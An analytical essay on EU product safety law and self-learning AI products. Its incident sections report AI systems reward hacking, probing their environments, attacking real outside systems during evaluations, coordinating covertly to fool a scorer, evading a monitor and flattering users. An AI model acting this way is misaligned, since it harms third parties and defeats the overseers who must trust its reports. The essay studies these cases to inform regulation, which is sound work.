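# Self-learning AI products that depart from their designers' intentions: does safety law need new human-control requirements?

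## Self-learning products and how safety law works

Product safety law sets out what a manufacturer must do before it may sell a product, and most checks take place before the sale. A self-learning product is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from machine learning, in which software derives rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some of these products keep learning after the sale and may come to act in ways their producer never intended. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raised the question for EU legislators of whether safety law needs new requirements to keep people in control of such products.

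A warehouse robot that carries pallets from the shelves to a loading dock might leave the factory able to drive, brake and steer around people. As it works, it records how long each trip took, where it had to brake and where its wheels slipped, and uses these records to adjust its speed and choice of aisle. After six months, it takes one corner faster than it ever did at the factory, because going faster saved time and nothing went wrong. Nobody at the manufacturer or the warehouse chose that speed. The manufacturer tested the robot properly, but at a slower speed. The question is whether the law should now require a person to approve the new speed, watch the robot or at least be able to switch the learning off, or whether the ordinary rules on design, testing and recall already cover the case.

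### Training, frozen models and learning in use

A machine-learning model is essentially a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in measurements (camera images, wheel speed, the weight of the load) and produces an instruction, such as a speed or a steering angle. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples until the instructions are close enough to the ones the developers want.

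*Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), by the consultancy CSES for the UK's product safety regulator, describes the usual steps in developing a model. Developers first define the problem and decide how to measure success. They then gather and clean data and split it into three parts. They use the first to set the model's parameters, the second to tune the settings that govern the learning itself, and the third to judge the finished model. They hold back the third part because a model can fit its training examples very closely and still do badly on new ones. Robots can also learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024), the Oslo law professor Mahler gives the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles by trying different movements and learning from the results.

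Developers usually stop training the model before the product goes on sale. The product then has a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change. A frozen model can still perform badly in situations it wasn't trained on. But unless randomness is deliberately built in, the same input keeps producing the same output, so what testers learned about the model before the sale remains true afterwards. Its surroundings can still change. If the warehouse lays a glossier floor, or the staff switch to dark jackets, the camera images no longer resemble the training data and performance may fall. Engineers call this drift, a term that also covers the gradual changes that come from learning in use.

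Learning in use means that a product changes its own model, settings or rules based on data it receives after the sale. CSES give the example of Face ID, which unlocks Apple's phones. It projects 30,000 infrared dots onto the user's face, compares the result with stored data and picks up small changes in the face each time the phone unlocks. After a bigger change, such as shaving off a beard, it asks for the passcode before it updates the stored face. The learning therefore has a narrow task, and a person confirms the large changes. The warehouse robot has no similar check. Its corner speed rises in small steps, none of them large enough to make anyone look.

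Products also change through updates. The manufacturer may collect data from all its robots, train a new model centrally and send it to every robot. The robots then behave differently, but people at the manufacturer chose the change and could test it first.

The word "self-learning" obscures whether a product still learns in use. Engineers use "learning" for the method, so people call a product self-learning even if its model learned only in the laboratory. In a footnote to its 2020 report, the European Commission conceded that the term mostly meant learning during training, and that machines, especially in healthcare, normally stop learning once training has succeeded. Machinery law has since introduced a similarly unclear phrase, "self-evolving behaviour", which legislators left undefined. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the phrase as covering frozen models too,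 arguing that their unpredictability comes from having learned, whenever that happened. Intertek sells related assessments and cites no official text for its reading, so this is an interested party's opinion. But by Intertek's own account, the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters, so if the phrase covers only systems that keep learning, the special rules would miss nearly all of them.

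### The laws

Four EU laws are relevant to self-learning products. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, with the heaviest for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, who markets a system it has developed or had developed, and the deployer, who uses the system professionally. The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines, including robots, and replaces an older directive in 2027. The General Product Safety Regulation requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products, and applies where no more specific law covers a risk. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without requiring the victim to prove fault. A new version covers products that reach the market after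 9 December 2026.

The Machinery Regulation is the main law for the warehouse robot. The General Product Safety Regulation protects consumers, and a logistics company isn't one. The AI Act matters less than it used to. In July 2026 legislators passed a package of amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. Only a few of the Act's articles still apply to machines directly. In exchange, the Commission must write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

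### From design to recall

EU product law follows much the same sequence for toys, lifts and robots. The early steps cover the product's whole life in advance, the middle steps cover its state at the moment of sale, and the last steps apply when something turns out to be wrong.

The manufacturer first decides the product's intended purpose. A robot might be intended to move pallets up to a certain weight, on level indoor floors, among trained staff. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as someone overloading the robot or riding on it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine has to be safe in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable conditions. The manufacturer therefore already has to predict mostly what people will do with the machine. If the machine keeps learning in use, the manufacturer must also predict how it will change its own behaviour.

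The manufacturer next carries out a risk assessment. It lists the hazards (crushing a foot, tipping a load, hitting someone at a blind corner), estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and reduces them, first through the design itself, then with guards, and finally with warnings for whatever remains. On Mahler's reading of the Machinery Regulation, the assessment must cover the machine's whole lifecycle, including the ways its makers intend it to evolve. A manufacturer that lets its robot learn to corner faster must therefore assess the faster cornering, up to whatever speed limit it builds in. Mahler worries that learned behaviour may go beyond the boundaries of the assessment on which the certification depends. A manoeuvre that nobody thought of is much harder to include in that assessment than a range of speeds.

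Products must meet a set of essential requirements, which for machines are listed in an annex to the Regulation. These requirements prescribe results and leave the technical solution open. The EU has legislated in this way since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), the official handbook to EU product rules. The detail is in harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but a product that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, while a manufacturer that uses another solution has to prove that its product meets them. For AI, this presumption is still largely unavailable. In the preamble to their July 2026 amendments, EU legislators admitted that the standards for high-risk systems were late and that compliance had become a heavier burden than they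 had expected.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. Manufacturers carry it out themselves for most machines, but for riskier ones they must use a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a state to do this work. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery for which outside assessment is compulsory. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that rely on machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such a system built in.

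So whether a notified body must be involved depends on what the learned part does. If the robot's learned software recognises people and triggers the brake, it performs a safety function and the notified body must examine it. If the software only picks routes and speeds, while a conventional laser scanner stops the robot whenever somebody steps in front of it, the manufacturer can probably do the assessment alone. But the learned part can still undermine the conventional one. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that has learned to travel at 2 metres per second instead of 1.5 needs almost 80 per cent more room to stop. A scanner set for the old speed would detect the person at the intended distance, but the robot would stop too late. The manufacturer can prevent this by capping the speed or making the scanner's range depend on it, but it has to anticipate the problem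 before the sale.

Conformity assessment is also the part of the procedure that relies most on the product not changing. In one common form, the notified body examines a single specimen, and the manufacturer then declares that the rest of the series matches it. Manufacturers must have procedures to keep series production in conformity, which in practice means making each robot like the last. They can do that for robots leaving the factory, but two identical robots that then spend six months learning, one in a cold store and one in a busy parcel depot, may no longer match each other or the specimen.

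After the assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which is its own statement that the product complies. The manufacturer must keep the technical file for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they have good reason and need it to check compliance. If a robot learns in use, they might find its code unchanged since the day of sale, because the numbers that determine its cornering speed are in its parameters.

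The key legal step in this sequence is the placing on the market, the first supply of a product in the EU. Each individual robot is placed on the market only once and must meet the requirements in force on that day. According to the European Commission, once the robot reaches the end-user, it no longer counts as new, and harmonisation law, the body of common EU product rules, stops applying to it. Nor does that law regulate what the end-user does with the robot. This cut-off is awkward because the robot starts learning at that point.

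Product safety law does not stop applying entirely once a product is sold. The Commission's handbook, which is guidance and does not bind courts, makes exceptions for the level of safety the product had to offer when it was sold and for measures such as recalls. Employers must ensure that work equipment is safe, so the warehouse company also has duties. Some later changes count as a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. The law can therefore still apply to a robot that has learned to drive dangerously, but no routine step requires anyone to compare the robot as it is now with the one described in the technical file.

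That leaves market surveillance, in which national authorities inspect products, ask for documents and can order a manufacturer to act. Where the risks justify it, the manufacturer must also test samples of what it has sold and investigate the results. If it has reason to believe that a machine doesn't comply, it must fix the fault, withdraw the machine if it is still in the supply chain, or recall it if users already have it. If the machine endangers people, the manufacturer must tell the authorities at once. Sampling works for ordinary machines because a fault in one unit is good evidence about the others, but testing a new unit reveals little about a robot that has been learning from its own experience for six months.

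### Human control and human oversight

Human control and human oversight are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Human control is the broad aim that people decide whether and how to delegate a decision to a machine, and can take it back. Human oversight is a legal requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand, monitor, override and stop it while it runs.

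Control and oversight can exist separately. A warehouse manager who lets the robots run unattended at night in a locked hall has control without oversight, because the manager has decided to delegate the work and can reverse that decision in the morning. In the day shift, a supervisor at a screen with a stop button may have oversight without control if the robots have gradually taken over a choice that no one decided to give them, such as how fast to pass the packing tables.

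Lawyers and engineers distinguish three degrees of human involvement. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the AI Act, takes them from guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote in 2019:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person takes part in every decision, so the robot proposes a route and waits for someone to approve it.
- Human-on-the-loop: the robot acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.
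- Human-in-command: a person decides whether, when and how to use the system at all, without necessarily following what it does from trip to trip.

The first would defeat the purpose of a robot that adjusts its speed many times a minute. Most people picture the second when they hear "oversight", but it would help with the fast corner only if the person at the screen knew how fast the robot used to take it. The third comes closest to control in the broad sense. A manager can take back the decision without watching any trips, by switching the learning off or having the robot reset to its factory settings every Monday.

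## How a product comes to act against its designers' intentions

A product can depart from its designers' intentions because it learned in use or because the provider replaced its model. It can also do so with the same model it had when it left the factory. Turning off learning, or resetting the product every week, helps only if learning in use caused the problem. Different people are in a position to notice each cause, so a rule that addresses one may do nothing about another. The causes overlap, and several of the real cases below involve more than one.

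### Learning in use from feedback

In another version of the warehouse robot example, the robot adjusts the distance it keeps from people. It leaves the factory keeping 1.0 metre away and cuts that distance by 2 per cent after each trip without a complaint. The manufacturer tested distances down to 0.5 metres and has no evidence about anything closer. The designers reasonably expected that a smaller gap would shorten detours and that people who felt crowded would complain.

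After n such trips the gap is 1.0 × 0.98ⁿ metres. The robot keeps 0.503 metres after 34 trips, which is still within the tested range, and 0.493 metres after 35, which isn't. At ten trips an hour, it would leave the tested range after three and a half hours, and after five hours, or 50 trips, it would pass people at about 0.36 metres. Nobody approved that change, and no single step looks dangerous, because the first reduces the gap by only 2 centimetres and the 35th by about 1 centimetre.

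The rule's weakness is that it treats silence as approval, when people also keep quiet because they are busy, have got used to the robot, or don't know how to complain. Giving complaints some weight may not help. If each complaint undid one cut, the gap would keep shrinking as long as fewer than half of all trips drew a complaint. If only one trip in twenty drew a complaint, that complaint would have to widen the gap by almost half to make up for the other nineteen trips.

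A worker at the packing tables can't see a difference of 1 or 2 centimetres from one trip to the next, though someone back from a day off might notice the change. The manufacturer knows the tested minimum but not the robot's current setting, unless the robot reports it. Only the robot's software has both numbers, and it could compare them after every trip if a designer had programmed it to.

In 2019 Hyundai announced a similar system, a cruise control for future vehicles that learns and imitates the driver's habits. According to Gardner Business Media's *Hyundai Touts AI-Based Cruise Control*, it learns how closely the driver follows other cars, keeps updating what it has learned, and is programmed not to pick up unsafe habits. Its feedback is better than the robot's because it copies what the driver does instead of inferring meaning from silence. But the safeguard covers only the habits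 that Hyundai's engineers recognised as unsafe.

The best-known case of learning in use going wrong is Tay, a chatbot with the conversational style of a 19-year-old that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model, according to *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Within hours it was posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported, and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). How much of this was learning is less clear than people usually assume, because eWeek describes Tay as first parroting users and only later producing offensive posts of its own, and a program can parrot without learning. Tay's misbehaviour was also easier to notice than the robot's, because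 it happened in public and all at once.

### A frozen model in new conditions

A frozen model does not change, so something in its surroundings must trigger the unintended behaviour. Suppose the robot's camera software learned only from pictures of people standing and walking. A worker kneels to tape up a box, the software detects nobody, and the robot drives on as if the aisle were empty. It would have done the same on the day it was sold. The manufacturer could have found the fault beforehand only if it had thought to test for kneeling, and if it didn't, warehouse staff will probably discover the fault through a near miss.

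Something similar happened on a larger scale in tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Before a release, Anthropic runs exercises in which a model must break into a mock computer system and retrieve hidden data. In four such exercises, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Across seven runs, four models attacked the systems of real outside organisations.

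Anthropic's first account, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic revised that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reporting that the models had plenty of evidence that the outside systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings in its written reasoning as simulated. When researchers restarted that run from several points with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

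So the new conditions set off the behaviour, but training had left the models prone to it. Anthropic found no single root cause. It suspects that models tend to conclude they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training tasks do take place in one. The company had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without those exercises more usable and Anthropic released it, but the company now says that leaving them out was a mistake.

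Anthropic's own testers were best placed to notice this behaviour, but they missed it. They had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of the company's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. However, these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

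### A goal taken literally

Machine learning works by improving a score, which is always a stand-in for what the designers want. Suppose workers complain about the robot by pressing a button at the packing tables. The designers want the robot to avoid disturbing people, but the score only counts button presses. A robot that keeps a metre away from people near the buttons and squeezes past them everywhere else gets a perfect score. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a manager who looks only at the score will think the robot is doing well, so someone has to watch it in the aisles to notice the problem.

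Reward hacking is when a model earns rewards in training by doing something its designers didn't intend. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on a security incident of July 2026. During training, one task asked a model to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The model found a way to reach the original and copied it. The training process rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs of the models involved. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased, especially when the tools a task called for didn't work.

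Tasks that have no honest solution make this worse. The July incident began in a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the models later discussed with each other while looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI could have seen the trend in its own records before the incident, and it concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also points out, fairly, that customers often want a model to find shortcuts, so it is hard to decide during training which ones are unacceptable. The same difficulty arises when the warehouse robot finds a faster route.

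### An update from the provider

If the manufacturer retrains its model on customers' complaint records and releases it as an update, the gap changes on every robot at once. This cause should be the easiest to catch, because the provider can test the new version before releasing it. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a good test of that expectation because OpenAI published a detailed account of what went wrong.

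An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that steer training, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

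Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback over the testers' impression and released the model. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

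In both cases, the designers used people's immediate reactions (ratings for GPT-4o, the absence of complaints for the robot) to measure whether those people were being served well. Unlike the robot, GPT-4o did not adjust itself while people used it. OpenAI's staff gathered the ratings, trained the model, tested it and decided to release it, so they could also withdraw it within days.

That distinction becomes less clear as updates become more frequent. In March 2026 the makers of the coding tool Cursor described a process that turns users' interactions with its AI model into training signals and produces a new version about every five hours. The improvements were small, with users keeping the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often, according to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of the company's account. The process also led to reward hacking, as the model learned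 to issue faulty commands to its software tools, which let it avoid negative scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor's developers noticed both problems. But a person who reviews a new version every five hours can do little more than check test results, and good test results misled OpenAI.

### Accumulated memory

A product can learn even if its model's parameters never change. Many AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps) keep notes on earlier tasks and feed the relevant ones into the model with each new task. Because the notes change the model's input, the same request can produce different behaviour in June than it did in January. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, therefore defines continual learning to include changes to the stored material around a model as well as to the model itself.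 The warehouse robot could learn this way from a note that passing close to the packing tables saved four seconds and drew no complaint.

Developers have good reasons to build products like this. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested a small language model on 109 tasks in four software environments, such as a single database or collection of code. Without learning, it solved 28.8 per cent of the tasks. When it could consult its earlier attempts, it solved 49.4 per cent, and also training its parameters along the way raised that only to 51.6 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from memory, which takes less computation than retraining. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a similar gain for a larger model whose parameters did not change. It succeeded 2.6 times as often with a memory of past feedback as with a fixed set of documents.

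However, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents working from memory often failed to inspect the current task or check their own results. Training the parameters as well restored some of those checks.

The effects on safety can be larger. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent draw lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests before it had any memory and 54.4 per cent afterwards. In another experiment, they gave models invented records of past customer contacts and the feedback each had received. They describe a customer-service agent that learns from such records that refunds earn good ratings and starts to offer refunds nobody has asked for. This is the same problem as the robot's. However, the researchers wrote most of these records by hand, so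 the experiment shows what a misleading memory can do but not how often one arises.

The closest evidence to the warehouse case comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on household-robot tasks. Each agent first built up a memory from harmless tasks only, then received harmful instructions. All seven carried out more of these instructions than they had before building the memory, with rates rising from between 15.6 and 30.1 per cent to between 21.2 and 39.0 per cent. When the agents kept adding to their memory during use, the rate rose early and no model returned to its starting level.

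Longer inputs alone can degrade a model's answers, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The rates then stayed near or below their original level, which suggests that the content of the notes, rather than their length, had raised the rates. Zhao and colleagues think the notes contain plenty about how to complete a task but almost nothing about when not to do it. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused harmless requests.

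These experiments measure whether an agent obeys a harmful instruction, as judged by another AI model. They don't show a robot becoming dangerous to bystanders during its normal work. A supervisor who read every note in the agent's memory would find nothing objectionable, because each one describes a harmless task that went well. The change shows up only when somebody tests the agent again with its memory in place.

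### Contact with other AI systems

If the warehouse has 35 robots that share one setting for the gap, one quiet trip by each robot is enough to bring the whole fleet's gap below the tested minimum. Each robot's log would show only one trip and one cut of 2 centimetres or less. Testing one robot alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shared setting also depends on the other robots' trips.

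Such sharing happened on a large scale in the incident that led to OpenAI's technical report. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one it didn't intend to release, and ran tens of thousands of agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments. Some agents found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared software service. About 1,200 used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an examination of the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

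Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score from the automatic scorer anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents got further together than any could have alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to collect information for the rest.

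The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 agent records, many of them extremely long. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The broad outline of their account is still secure, because OpenAI's own report agrees with it on the central points.

OpenAI had several warning signs, but nobody put them together. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline and closed several gaps, but the leaders handling incidents did not realise how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported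 that the company was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July. As in Anthropic's case, the tests ran without the protections that customers get. OpenAI later found that its usual product settings could make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer.

### How many cases involved learning in use

Tay is the only released product in these cases whose own learning after release probably contributed to its misbehavior, and copying explains part of what it did. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings before it released the update. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models acquired their habits in training and then misbehaved in tests. OpenAI's agents passed on discoveries through the message board, which worked somewhat like a shared memory, but they had not been sold as a product. Cursor's model is a borderline case. It changes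 every few hours because of how people use it, but the company does the training and releases each version. None of the cases involved a machine that could collide with a person.

This is weak evidence that learning in use is rare or harmless. Companies investigate and publish sudden, conspicuous failures, and a robot that moves closer to people a centimetre at a time is unlikely to produce one until it hits someone. CSES found little evidence in 2021 of real harm from AI in consumer products, and said one reason might be that it is hard to work out what part the AI played in an incident. Research on robots also still draws on research on software. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the risks of AI in physical machines, cites Shao and colleagues' work on software agents to explain how self-modifying systems become less safe.

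Software products increasingly learn after sale, mostly through memory. ChatGPT could already remember things about its users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, and the company said this memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Systems that change a model's parameters during use are also moving from research toward products. *CLaaS* (2026) describes one that retrains an agent on its own work while customers use it through an ordinary chat interface. Customers of such a product would have no obvious way to tell that the model had changed.

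## The argument from unintended decisions to human control

The European Commission made its case for human control of self-learning products in just four sentences of its 2020 report. Paraphrased, they run:

1. Self-learning may lead a product to take decisions that depart from what its producer first intended, and so from what its users expect.
2. This raises questions about human control, so that people could choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, in pursuit of goals that people have set.
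3. EU product safety law does not explicitly address human oversight of self-learning products.
4. The relevant laws may lay down specific requirements for human oversight as a safeguard, from the design of a product and throughout its life.

The Commission offered this argument for public consultation, publishing the report alongside a White Paper on AI, and its use of "may" left legislators free to do nothing. The argument also shifts from control to oversight. A warehouse manager who caps the robot's cornering speed and goes home for the night has provided control but not oversight. Someone could therefore accept the need for control and still want a law that requires speed caps instead of supervisors.

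### Where the idea of control came from

In a footnote, the Commission credits the idea of control to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, published in June 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group the Commission had set up a year earlier. The paper makes 33 recommendations to the EU institutions and member states.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference on beneficial AI and which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed, already included the principle that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The Commission's version is nearly the same but adds the word "products": "humans could choose how and whether delegating decision [sic] to AI products and systems".

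The origin matters because the Asilomar principle on human control was about who gets to decide, not about product safety. The list has a separate principle that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and another on systems that improve or copy themselves. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, an article for the same institute, explained the human control principle with everyday travel. Most people let a map app choose their route, and many look forward to letting a car do the driving, but Conn asked whether they are ready to let the car choose the destination. A car that took its passengers to a restaurant they didn't want would have taken that decision from them without endangering anybody.

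The Commission applied a general principle about delegation to safety law, which exists to prevent injuries. The argument works there only if unintended decisions are linked to danger.

### What the Commission conceded in its footnotes

The Commission qualified its argument in two footnotes. In one, it conceded that "self-learning" mostly meant learning during training, and concluded that, for the time being, the autonomous behaviour of AI systems did not imply that products were performing tasks their developers had not foreseen. That comes close to withdrawing the first step of the argument, at least for products on sale in 2020. The argument is then a warning about products that might come later.

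The warning holds up better than the reassurance now that more products learn after sale. The reassurance was doubtful even for models that do not change after sale. The Commission may have meant only that the product sticks to its assigned task. But the warehouse robot can endanger a kneeling worker it fails to detect while still moving pallets as its developers intended.

The Commission wrote that the legislation did not explicitly address oversight, but added in the other footnote that existing general duties might still make it necessary in a given case. Suppose the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the robot is safe in a crowded packing area only if somebody nearby can stop it. The manufacturer must then provide for someone to do so, even though no article mentions oversight.

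An explicit requirement could therefore spell out a duty that manufacturers already have, which would help those unsure what the law expects of them. Or it could demand oversight even where the risk assessment finds no need for it. The second option is a much bigger step, and would require reason to think that risk assessments of self-learning products tend to miss something.

### Whether unintended means unsafe

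A robot that learns to slow down at a corner where people often step out becomes safer by doing something nobody planned. The Commission allowed for such cases elsewhere in its report, where it suggested that connected products might use the data they receive to adapt and become safer. A product can also do exactly what its designers wanted and still be dangerous. If an engineer raises the speed of every robot and forgets to adjust the scanners, the new speed is intended, but the robots will stop too late.

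For safety law, it matters more whether a product's behaviour is within the range that somebody tested than whether anybody intended it. A manufacturer's evidence of safety covers only the behaviour it tested and what it can reasonably infer from those tests. Suppose it tested a robot's cornering at up to 2 metres per second, with the scanner set to match. A robot that learned to corner at 1.8 metres per second might surprise everyone, but it would still stop in time. At 2.2 it might also be safe, but nobody would have good grounds for believing so. The tested range is also easier to check than the designers' intentions, because an inspector can compare it with the robot's log.

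This works less well for behaviour that can't be expressed as a single number. There is no obvious tested range for how a robot treats people in unusual postures, or for what it does when two people block an aisle from opposite ends. The designers' intentions are still useful in such cases. If the designers meant the robot to stop for anybody in its path, driving past a kneeling worker is a fault, whether or not they tested for kneeling.

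That fault does not come from learning in use, and the Commission gave similar examples. It described a system that has trouble recognising objects in poor light, and fruit-picking robots that classify fruit correctly more than 90 per cent of the time but could injure an animal or a person because of gaps in their data. It discussed these under the heading of data and asked whether the law should require better data. It discussed self-learning separately and proposed human oversight for it. Yet a worker hit by a robot suffers the same injury whether the robot's decision results from gaps in its data or from self-learning, and the producer did not intend the decision in either case.

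So the argument is weaker than it looks if it depends on self-learning, and stronger if it covers any product whose behaviour its producer can't fully predict. The Commission went some way in this direction by also suggesting that human oversight be considered for opaque algorithms "when relevant". Learning in use adds the problem that evidence from before the sale can become outdated even if the robot's surroundings stay the same. That is a good reason to check the product again later, but it doesn't mean somebody has to watch it all the time.

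### Control without a supervising person

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, describes how people hand tasks to AI by giving it a goal and constraints and letting it work out the means. Driverless cars have to work this way because they must avoid accidents in a split second, with no time to consult anyone. A supervisor can also be too slow to stop the warehouse robot, even though it has less momentum than a car. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the supervisor takes one second to notice a danger and press stop, the robot travels 2 metres before it starts to brake.

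A speed cap has no such delay. If the manufacturer puts the cap in conventional software that the learned part can't change, it applies on every trip. It also satisfies the control principle quite well, since a person decided in advance how much to delegate. The same is true of a switch that turns off learning, or a rule that limits the robot to routes a person has approved.

Control can also come from outside the company. The Commission pointed to railways, where anyone who wants to make a significant change to the system must obtain a safety report from an independent assessment body. A similar rule for the robot might require an outside engineer to examine its learned settings before they go beyond the tested range. Unlike a supervisor on the warehouse floor, the engineer would have time to read the logs and run tests.

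However, limits and outside checks both depend on somebody thinking of the hazard first. A speed cap does nothing about a robot that learns to wait in front of a fire exit because it is rarely disturbed there, and an outside engineer whose checklist covers only speed and distance might miss the problem. A person who works near the robot would probably notice, and would know that it was wrong without consulting a specification. This is the best argument for adding human oversight to technical limits. It assumes that the person is paying attention and has the authority to intervene, and how well people monitor and intervene in practice is a question for experiments.

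In its 2017 resolution asking the Commission for legislation on robotics, Mahler recounts, the European Parliament wanted people and robots to work together on the basis of the robot's predictability and its "directability", meaning that people can tell it what to do. Technical limits mostly make a robot more predictable, while oversight mostly makes it easier to direct. A robot that has learned something unexpected has become less predictable, so limits are the more natural first response. The Machinery Regulation broadly follows this logic. On Mahler's reading, it uses supervision to deal with a robot's autonomy and limits on self-learning to prevent unexpected behaviour.

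### How much the law needed to change

People who thought existing law was enough could cite the 2020 report in support. The Commission wrote there that product safety law is technology neutral and so can apply to AI products even where it doesn't mention them. The Machinery Directive then in force already required that a software fault in a machine's control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. This kind of law requires a robot to be safe whatever the cause of the hazard. An explicit oversight requirement could even do harm if it led a manufacturer to pay for a control room instead of fitting a reliable speed cap.

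Industry took a milder version of this position. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for digital technology companies, wanted any new rules to target specific uses and to distinguish between business and consumer products. It also warned that assessing AI systems before sale could be difficult in practice. CIPL (2021), a company-funded data-policy think tank, wanted regulation to cover only high-risk uses and to fit in with the EU's existing technology-neutral laws. Academics at Telecom Paris similarly proposed referring to existing regulations for health and safety risks and updating them where AI brings specific new risks. DIGITALEUROPE and CIPL represent companies that would bear the costs of new rules, but even they accepted that some new rules might be justified.

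The best reply to them is in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which became the Machinery Regulation. The old directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movements and contained no requirements for machines without one, so it was not neutral about moving machines. The manufacturer of a driverless pallet robot could not learn from it what should take the driver's place. The Commission was also concerned that manufacturers might not be able to fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. If they can't, a general duty to assess risks is not enough. The directive also did not allow national governments to fill the gap with stricter rules of their own.

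The lack of a driver is a reason to require some form of supervision, whereas an incomplete risk assessment is a reason to limit what the machine can learn or to reassess it later. The 2020 report went straight from learning to oversight, but the machinery proposal listed learning and driverless machines as separate concerns.

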